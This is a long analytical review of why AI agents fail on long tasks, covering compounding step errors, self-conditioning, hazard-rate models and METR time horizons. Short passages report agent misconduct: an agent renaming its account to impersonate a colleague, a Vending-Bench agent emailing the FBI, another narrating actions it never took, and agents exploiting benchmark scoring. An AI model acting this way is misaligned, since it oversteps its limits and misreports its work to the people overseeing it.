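If a mistake ruins the job, any further mistakes it causes don't affect end-to-end success, but they do lower the agent's average step accuracy. Putting that average into the formula therefore underestimates the success rate. The effect could be large, since Rahman and colleagues found that most faulty actions followed from earlier mistakes.

The better figure is the accuracy of each step when every earlier step was correct. Subtracting it from 1 gives the hazard rate, the chance of failing at that step under the same condition. Multiplying these accuracies across all steps gives the exact chance of a run with no errors, whether or not errors are independent.

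Estimating a task's success rate from a single per-step accuracy assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task. Suppose an agent has 99% accuracy on each of the first ten steps of a 20-step task and 97% on each of the last ten. Someone who measured only the first ten would predict a success rate of 82%, but the actual rate would be 67%. If the hardest steps came first, the same method would give too low an estimate. The next section covers experiments on whether accuracy changes during a task.

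Using the average accuracy of all twenty steps gives almost the right answer here, but it can be far off when one step is much harder than the rest. An agent might do nineteen steps perfectly but lack permission to create the second webhook address. Its average step accuracy is 95%, which gives a predicted success rate of 36%, but it can never finish the task. Even when steps are independent, unequal accuracies always make the true success rate lower than the rate calculated from their average.

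The simple formula assumes that **every step is needed**, so its estimate is too low when some mistakes are harmless or a step has a backup. For example, a mistake in the summary at step 20 of the payment upgrade doesn't affect what customers pay. If mistakes at five of the twenty steps were harmless in this way, an agent with 95% step accuracy would succeed 46% of the time instead of 36%. For backups, Carhart describes a missile guidance system that works 75% of the time. Two of them, with a reliable way of switching to the second, would work 94% of the time.

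The formula is again too pessimistic if it counts mistakes that the agent later fixes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps, but tests let it find and fix half of them. Only 2.5% of steps then stay wrong, and success over twenty steps rises from 36% to 60%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that agents seldom recover without an outside signal, so the size of this effect depends on the checks available, which a later section examines.

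### How big is a step?

The proof in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* applies to "a chosen decomposition" of a task into steps. An agent's work has no natural unit, so someone has to choose the steps. That choice changes the accuracy figure that people quote, but it needn't change the prediction for the whole job. Ten steps at 99.9% accuracy each are equivalent to one larger step at about 99%.

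The table describes a single agent that completes 82% of payment upgrades. The numbers of turns and tokens are invented.

| What counts as a step | Steps in the job | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A phase of the work | 4 | 95.1% |
| A row in the first section's table | 20 | 99% |
| A turn of the agent's loop | 200 | 99.9% |
| A token | 40,000 | 99.9995% |

Carhart made the same point about missiles. If at most 5% of missiles may fail and engineers divide each one into five large components, each component can fail about 1% of the time. If they divide it into 50 smaller components, each can fail only 0.1% of the time. Because the rate depends on how finely the whole is divided, one researcher's error rate per token isn't comparable to another's error rate per action.

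The number of steps in a single recorded run can vary widely depending on what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The log records 201 events and 98 actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and they caused the failure.

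The number of steps also depends on how well the agent works. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, and point out that a task requiring twenty operations can take eighty if the agent fails repeatedly. Counting the extra operations can make a clumsy agent look accurate. Suppose an agent finishes 36% of its jobs and takes eighty operations where twenty would do. Its success rate implies a step accuracy of 95% if the researcher counts the twenty required operations, but 98.7% if all eighty are counted.

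Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of steps, as Sinha and colleagues do in their experiments, but they acknowledge that this is harder in real work, where the agent's plan can affect both how many actions it takes and how accurate each one is.

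## Does the error rate per step stay constant?

The formula *p*^*n* assumes that the hundredth step of a task is no riskier than the first. That could be wrong in two ways. An agent might become less accurate as a task goes on, even if all its work so far is correct. Or a mistake might make it less accurate on the steps that follow. The second effect matters for end-to-end success only when the agent can still complete the task after its first mistake.

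### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues looked for both effects with an easy but tedious task. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the words supply the plan, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

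The researchers tested seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

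The researchers judged each turn against the total the model had just reported, even if that total was wrong, so an early error didn't make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. Most of the errors came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

### Planting mistakes in the record

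Accuracy might have fallen simply because the conversation was getting longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers before asking for the next one. In one version every earlier answer was correct, and in the others a chosen share were wrong. They compared accuracy at turn 100, where the conversation was equally long in every version.

When the record contained no mistakes, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. In this second effect, called self-conditioning, a model makes more mistakes when the text it is reading contains its own earlier mistakes.

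Larger models lost much less accuracy as the task got longer. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. But their accuracy also fell when the record contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict likely text. A model that can pick up a pattern from correct examples can also pick one up from wrong answers, and larger models are better at both.

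The version with a correct record measures the hazard rate, which stayed close to zero for 100 turns in the largest models. So self-conditioning doesn't refute the simple formula on this task, as long as *p* is the accuracy after a correct record.

Using average accuracy instead would make the estimate too low, as explained in the previous section. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives a rough model in which each error raises the chance of later ones. If the base error rate is *q* and each earlier error adds *c* to it, the average error rate at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1). With invented values of 1% for *q* and 0.05 for *c*, the error rate reaches 2.5% by step 20. The average over the 20 steps is 1.65%, and using that in the formula for success gives a rate of 72%. But a run with no errors has no earlier errors to raise its risk, so the true chance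 of completing all 20 steps without an error is 82%. The paper doesn't fit this model to data.

### Thinking before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning ("thinking") before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers over likely continuations. The second is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn more independently. Two results fit the second reason. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and an ordinary model did better when the researchers showed it only the most recent turns.

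Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) offer some support for the role of reinforcement learning. They inserted artificial errors into worked solutions and trained models to correct them. This did little to improve performance, partly because the artificial errors differed from the models' own. When a model detected its own error, it often repeated the same wrong answer.

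Written reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of words at once and found the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed about six at most. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900.

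Those figures are from 2025, and newer models have replaced all four models tested. A current agent could also write a short program to do the sum. The experiment still shows that self-conditioning can exist separately from the effect of length, but not how common either is in real work. To find out, researchers have lengthened more realistic tasks.

### Longer versions of the same task

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduced the HORIZON test in April 2026. The test covers more than 700 tasks in four areas: using websites, operating a computer through typed commands, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. The researchers lengthened the command-line and database tasks by inserting extra steps that even a perfect agent would need. For websites and the robot, they combined several tasks into one. A task's length therefore depended on the steps it required, and an agent's mistakes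 didn't add to it.

The study covers more than 3,100 runs and plots results for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in all four areas. Success rates stayed level or fell gradually for the first few extensions, then dropped sharply. They collapsed after very few extensions on website tasks and declined steeply from early on in robot tasks, but held up longer on command-line and database tasks.

Success falls with length even if accuracy per step never changes, so the shape of this decline is more informative than the decline itself. With 80% accuracy on each subtask, success would fall from 80% on one subtask to 64% on two, 51% on three and 41% on four, so the largest drop would come first. A plateau followed by a sharp drop means that each extra subtask became riskier. But the tasks themselves may be the cause. Combining several tasks creates extra work, such as checking that a later action hasn't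 undone an earlier one, and some of the added steps may be harder.

HORIZON also sorts failures into seven types, which can overlap:

- the agent misses a change in its surroundings
- it misunderstands the instructions
- it plans badly
- it builds on its own earlier mistakes
- it makes a false assumption
- it ignores an instruction that is still in front of it
- it loses information that no longer fits in its memory

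The first four types made up 72.5% of the failures and the last three 27.5%. A language model sorted the failures, and on 40 runs it agreed well with a person, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers conclude that planning and memory problems become dominant on long tasks, though their overall figures support this better for planning than for memory.

Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to lead to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. The decline was much smaller when the same model ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness. If the score behaved like a success rate, a constant accuracy of around 88% per stage could produce the decline seen without Codex CLI, so this result doesn't show that the error rate per stage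 rises.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tests current models on tasks divided into segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a segment in 88% of the runs that reached it, and GLM-5.3-Flash in 74%. Claude passed all six segments in 47% of its runs, and GLM in 16%. The paper describes this as consistent with small differences compounding. But the averages are geometric means of the pass rates at each segment, so raising them to the sixth power gives the share of runs that pass all six, whether or not the rates are equal. Testing for a constant rate would require comparing the pass rates of individual segments.

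Some evidence goes the other way. In *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of long web tasks when limited to 100 steps and 76.5% when allowed 200. Its efficiency score barely changed, from 1.06% to 1.08%. The agent was evidently still doing useful work after step 100. Many tasks counted as failures at that point were merely unfinished, so a strict step limit can make long tasks look harder for an agent than they are.

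### Damage over repeated edits

An agent that edits a document for weeks may leave mistakes that carry over into later edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this by giving models pairs of edits, the second of which undoes the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. After each such round trip, software compared the result with the original. The test used real documents from 52 fields, and the main experiment had ten round trips, or 20 edits.

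Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the best of the 19 models, lost an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage came from round trips in which the document's score fell by at least ten points, and many other round trips did almost no harm.

Laban and colleagues report how many runs had suffered at least one such drop by various points, which lets us calculate the chance in each round trip that a run with no large drop so far will have one.

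| Round trips | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| 2–3 | 5.4% | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| 4–5 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 6–7 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 8–10 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

For all three models, the risk was lower at the end than at the start, probably because the easily damaged documents failed early and left the sturdier ones. Most documents also had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips repeated edits that the model might already have completed safely. The lower risk therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models got better at editing.

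The simple formula would be too pessimistic here. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip. Losing the same proportion each time would have left 56% after ten, but the actual score was 71.5%. The score kept falling, though, and was below 60% after 50 round trips.

The model made each edit in a new session with no record of its earlier attempts, so errors could reach later edits only through the document. The test is therefore a good guide to repeated delegation, but a poor guide to self-conditioning in a long conversation.

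The scores will also become outdated quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, ended with 14.7%, and GPT-5.4 was released 16 months later. Python code was already an exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

### One early wrong assumption

Programming failures often begin early in a run. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. Two people identified the error that decided each run's outcome, starting from a language model's draft.

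The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the median decisive error came at step 7. In half the runs, the agent made no successful repair after about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

This doesn't mean that the early steps were riskier. If every step had the same 8.4% chance of a decisive error, the average such error would come at step 12 and the median at step 8, close to the actual figures of 12 and 7. The runs were also long partly because the agents kept working after they had failed. A proper test would count, at each step, the runs that had not yet had a decisive error, including those that later succeeded.

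The most common decisive error, found in 30.7% of the failed runs, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23.

When most failures come from one wrong assumption, the number of steps in a task doesn't reliably predict success. An agent that misunderstands its surroundings at the start of 20% of its runs, but makes no other mistakes, will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of any length. If we estimated its accuracy per step from ten-step tasks and assumed that accuracy was constant, we would predict only 11% success on 100-step tasks.

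*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows how much damage one misunderstanding can do. In the simulation, an agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It orders stock by email, sets prices and tells a helper agent when to refill the machine. Each decision is simple, but a run can contain 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. But Claude's results varied widely. It made money in three of its five runs and sold nothing in the worst one. OpenAI's o3-mini made money in four of five runs. Weaker models failed more often.

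The collapses usually began when the agent assumed, on the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, that the goods had already come. If they arrived later in the day, the helper reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Waiting would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet declared the business closed, then emailed the FBI to report the continuing $2 fee as a crime. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions without requesting them, and continued to do so for about 1,300 messages.

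A few runs recovered, including one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually noticed the date on a delivery email and began selling again. Most did not, and in those runs accuracy is high before the misunderstanding and close to zero afterwards, so an average over the whole run doesn't describe either period.

These models are now old, and Backlund and Petersson ran each one only five times. But running a simulated business for a long time is still difficult. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents manage a network of vending machines, four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. An agent can do worse than that program without collapsing, so the result doesn't show that newer models fail in the same way.

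### Lost information and forgotten goals

Chen and colleagues distinguish between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether the system keeps information for later. An agent can work through a long task without reading a long text at once if the harness summarises earlier work, but the summary may leave out something important.

Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits didn't cause the collapses in their simulation. Their agents could read only the most recent 30,000 tokens, and there was almost no correlation (0.167) between the day this space filled up and the day sales stopped. This is weak evidence because it compares averages for just nine models, and it doesn't rule out lost information as the cause. Old messages start to disappear once the space is full, and Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days later. Sonnet could save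 notes and did so every day in its longest successful run, but it never read them.

HORIZON includes examples of agents ignoring information they still had. An agent shopping for a new product first selected the "new" filter, but after a long search it put a refurbished item in the basket. The instruction was still in the text it was reading. Both kinds of forgetting can raise the hazard rate as a run goes on, because they can cause a first mistake in work that has been correct so far.

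An agent can also remember its goal but spend its effort on the wrong part of it. In one Odysseys task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to plan a birthday weekend in New York. It spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for every weekend in May, never opened the pages for individual events, and used up all 200 steps without writing the plan.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested whether agents abandon a course of action over time. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one. Agents waited to the end in 82.4% of 84,540 runs across eight models.

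In 6.2% of the runs, the agent took the smaller reward at the start. When it waited, its chance of giving in at each later step averaged only about 0.7%, which doesn't look like a steady loss of resolve. Early on, agents mostly gave temptation as their reason, and later they wrote more about costs, benefits and tiredness. Bogdanov and colleagues treat these explanations as generated text that may not reveal why the models acted. The models were small or old, and the rules allowed them to take the smaller reward, so the result is weak evidence about whether a current agent would abandon a user's instructions.

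### Repeated slips

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that similar failures, in which the agent repeated an earlier mistake or built on it, made up about 20% of failed runs on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do, and telling this apart from self-conditioning requires altering the record of its earlier steps.

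*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that agents based on small models often repeat a failed tool request immediately after seeing an explicit error message. It cites earlier work showing that the more often a sentence appears in a text, the more likely a model is to write it again.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that a failed attempt also harms the next one if it remains in the record. On bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, the agent should have solved 98.6% of tasks within three tries if its attempts were independent, but it solved 81.2%. Yang's model matches that figure almost exactly by assuming that errors at each step are 7.1 times as likely after the first failure. But an adjustable ratio can be set to match a single number, and differences in task difficulty could also explain the gap, so the 7.1 is not a reliable measure of self-conditioning.

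The newest models seem to repeat commands less often. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra repeated an earlier command 28% of the time in the first 40 steps of long command-line runs, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some repetition is sensible, such as running the tests again after a change, so these figures aren't error rates.

An earlier mistake may even help an agent recover from later ones, if the agent corrected it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in *When to Intervene?*, made by agents using desktop programs and websites and running on models including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent had already recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. After the first recovery, the record contains a correction that the agent can copy. But some types of error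 may also be consistently easier to fix, which would produce the same difference without any learning.

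## Success rates by task length

The largest dataset on how success falls with task length comes from METR, which has tested agents on tasks that take people from one second to more than a day. METR summarises each agent's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task also counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand agents could each solve one.

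### From human times to a horizon

METR begins by timing how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Picking out a certain type of file from four filenames takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

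Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's recorded length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

Each agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. Software scores the runs, and a numerical score counts as a pass if it matches what a person would achieve. Reviewers also look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring.

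Finally, the researchers fit a curve to each agent's results. The predicted success rate on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length with a predicted success rate of 80%, is *h* × 4^(−1/β). If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the agent should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

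Real agents usually have flatter curves than that. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a larger gap for that model, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

A 50% success rate at some length is an average over tasks that can have very different success rates. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

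### The estimates so far

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and published new estimates. Every row of the table uses these new estimates except the last, which comes from Lee.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
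| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, so the January figures may have changed since.

The last interval is so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, the researchers need tasks that it usually fails, and few were left. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May 2026 METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

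Kinniment and colleagues updated the estimates in November 2026, adding tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier set. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but METR's headline figures are normally for a 50% success rate.

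The doubling time depends on the period measured, so the 3.6-month figure isn't clear evidence that progress is speeding up. The original study found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR found 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024, and the new figure lies between those two.

Faisal also reports two limits that METR acknowledges: there are only a few of the judgment tasks described earlier, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR already lacked measured times in January, when it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could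 easily cost more than a million dollars.

Horizons on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to other work. Naam argues that horizons inside AI companies are far shorter, a claim discussed in a later section.

### Errors in the human times

Mistakes in the human times affect the measured horizons more than the trend. If every recorded time were half the true one, every agent's measured horizon would be half its true length, but horizons would still double at the same pace.

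ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR also uses times only from people who completed a task, and accounting for those who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

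The trend is reliable only if the errors are about the same size for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks may be longer than they appear, and the true doubling time could be different.

An error of this sort may have affected the results when Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on those tasks, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the SWE-bench estimates may be too short, especially for the easier tasks, which would make the trend steeper.

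Measured task length also depends heavily on whose time is used. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes an outsider a 40-hour week would take a maintainer about two to eight hours.

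### A constant risk of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that success falls with task length because agents have a constant hazard rate. Under this model, if nothing has gone wrong so far, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its success rate therefore has a half-life, meaning that it halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. Zhao recounts that Ord found this model fitted METR's original data well.

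The success rate at length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the agent's horizon. This is the same formula as for chained steps, with each minute of human work as one step. An agent with a ten-hour horizon has about a 0.12% chance of failing in each minute, and should complete 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but the half-life model predicts that they would always be about 3.1 times shorter, the same ratio as for chained steps. For Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes.

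In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number, the shape κ, making the success rate 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ). When κ is 1, the curve is the same as the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

According to Zhao, Hamilton estimated a shape of between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. At a shape of 0.6, the risk of failure in the hundredth minute is about 40% of the risk in the tenth. The lower shape for people means their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. At ten times the 50% horizon, the success rate would be 0.1% with a constant hazard, 6% with a shape of 0.6 and 20% with a shape of 0.37.

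Ord changed position in February 2026, writing that agents probably don't have a half-life and that their hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on." That would be good news for long tasks, because an agent that got through the early part, perhaps because it had understood the problem correctly, would then be less likely to fail at any given point. It would also be a reason to check the early work most carefully.

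### The unknown 99% horizon

Suppose METR measures a 50% horizon of 600 minutes. The table shows the agent's horizons at higher success rates, in minutes, for three curves its results might follow. The value of 0.8 for β is assumed but realistic.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull with shape 0.6 | METR's formula with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 80% | 193 | 91 | 106 |
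| 90% | 91 | 26 | 38 |
| 99% | 8.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The constant-hazard and Weibull curves have the same 50% horizon, but the task lengths they predict differ by a factor of two at 80% success and 17 at 99%. Someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised and fail only once in a hundred tasks could trust it with nine-minute tasks under one curve but only half-minute tasks under the other.

This uncertainty also affects forecasts. If a 50% horizon of 40 hours doubles every 3.6 months and the shape of the curve stays the same, the 99% horizon would reach eight hours in about 14 months with a constant hazard, or about 28 months with a Weibull shape of 0.6. In an October 2026 preprint that Zhao cites, Pranay Mahendrakar argued that the trend at 50% barely depends on which account of failure is right, but that every forecast about high reliability does depend on it.

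Measuring the 99% horizon directly would resolve the question, but METR says this would take many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even the 95% horizon. In their data, success rates also jump between the tasks that take people less than a minute and the longer ones, which come from a different collection, so the short end of the curve may partly reflect the change of collection.

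Faulty tasks would also greatly reduce the measured horizon at high success rates. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of 600 minutes, but 0.5% of the tasks have broken tests that fail every answer. The measured 50% horizon drops only to 596 minutes, and the 80% horizon from 193 to 189, but the 99% horizon halves, from 8.7 to 4.4. If 1% of the tasks are broken, the agent can't reach 99% at any task length, so the measured 99% horizon is zero.

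In a set of 228 tasks, 1% is about two tasks. METR found problems in more tasks than that when it enlarged its set. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. Tasks that agents can cheat on raise the estimate, because they let bad work pass.

METR expects the true horizon at high reliability to follow a trend similar to the one at 50% and 80%. That may well be right, but when the horizon reaches a given length also depends on where it starts. In the forecast above, the 99% horizon grows at the same rate under both curves but takes twice as long to reach eight hours under one of them.

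### Easy and hard tasks together

METR's curve compares different tasks, though Hamilton and Ord treated it as a record of what happens during a task. The agent's results at eight hours come from eight-hour tasks, not from the eighth hour of tasks it began well.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure seem to fall when it doesn't. Suppose half the tasks of any given length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Within each group, the risk is constant. The agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour's worth of a hard task and about a 4% chance in each hour's worth of an easy one.

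| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Apparent risk per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 27% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 6% |
| 16 hours | Practically 0 | 50% | 25% | 4% |

As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from easy ones. The overall column alone therefore gives the false impression that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes along. Similarly, the easily damaged documents in the previous section failed early. Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

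Zhao proves the extent of this problem with a model in which each task has its own difficulty factor *Z*, which is high if the task is unusually risky for its length. The agent completes a task of length *t* with probability e^(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* only sets the time scale. The exponent *k* determines whether the hazard falls (*k* < 1), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* > 1) during a task.

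If METR's formula describes the overall results, then for any *k* equal to or greater than β, some spread of task difficulty will produce the same curve. A curve with a β of 0.8 could come from tasks whose risk falls slightly (*k* = 0.8), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises steeply (*k* = 2), and more data of the same kind could not tell us which. The same is true of the Weibull, so Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 for some agents shows only that *k* is at least 0.6.

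If the curve is steep enough that β is above 1, *k* must also be above 1, and the hazard must rise. β is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues reported ratios between a quarter and a sixth, which mostly leave open whether the hazard rises, stays constant or falls.

### What repeated runs add

METR runs each task several times, and Zhao shows that the agreement between runs supplies the missing information. The chance that two runs of a task both succeed is the square of the chance that one does, or e^(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*). A single run has the same chance of succeeding on a task that has the same difficulty factor *Z* but is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This holds for every *Z*, so it still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks.

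Requiring two successes out of two, a measure called pass^2, shortens every horizon by a factor of 2^(1/*k*). With a constant hazard (*k* = 1) the factor is 2, since doing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing an equally tricky two-hour task once. The factor is less than 2 if the risk rises during a task (*k* > 1), because the two-hour task is then riskier, and more than 2 if the risk falls (*k* < 1). This means pass^2 can distinguish the three possibilities for the curve with a β of 0.8. If the single-run horizon is 600 minutes, the two-run horizon is 252 minutes for *k* = 0.8, 300 for *k* = 1 and 424 for *k* = 2.

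By the same reasoning, the horizon for four successes out of four is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/*k*). A constant hazard (*k* = 1) would make it four times shorter, but Merlet Echavarría found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises.

Zhao then analysed METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs on the original set of tasks and 24,008 on the enlarged one, with some overlap. No model's 95% confidence interval for the two-run factor lay entirely above 2. The data therefore provide no evidence that the risk falls during a task, though Zhao notes that they don't rule it out.

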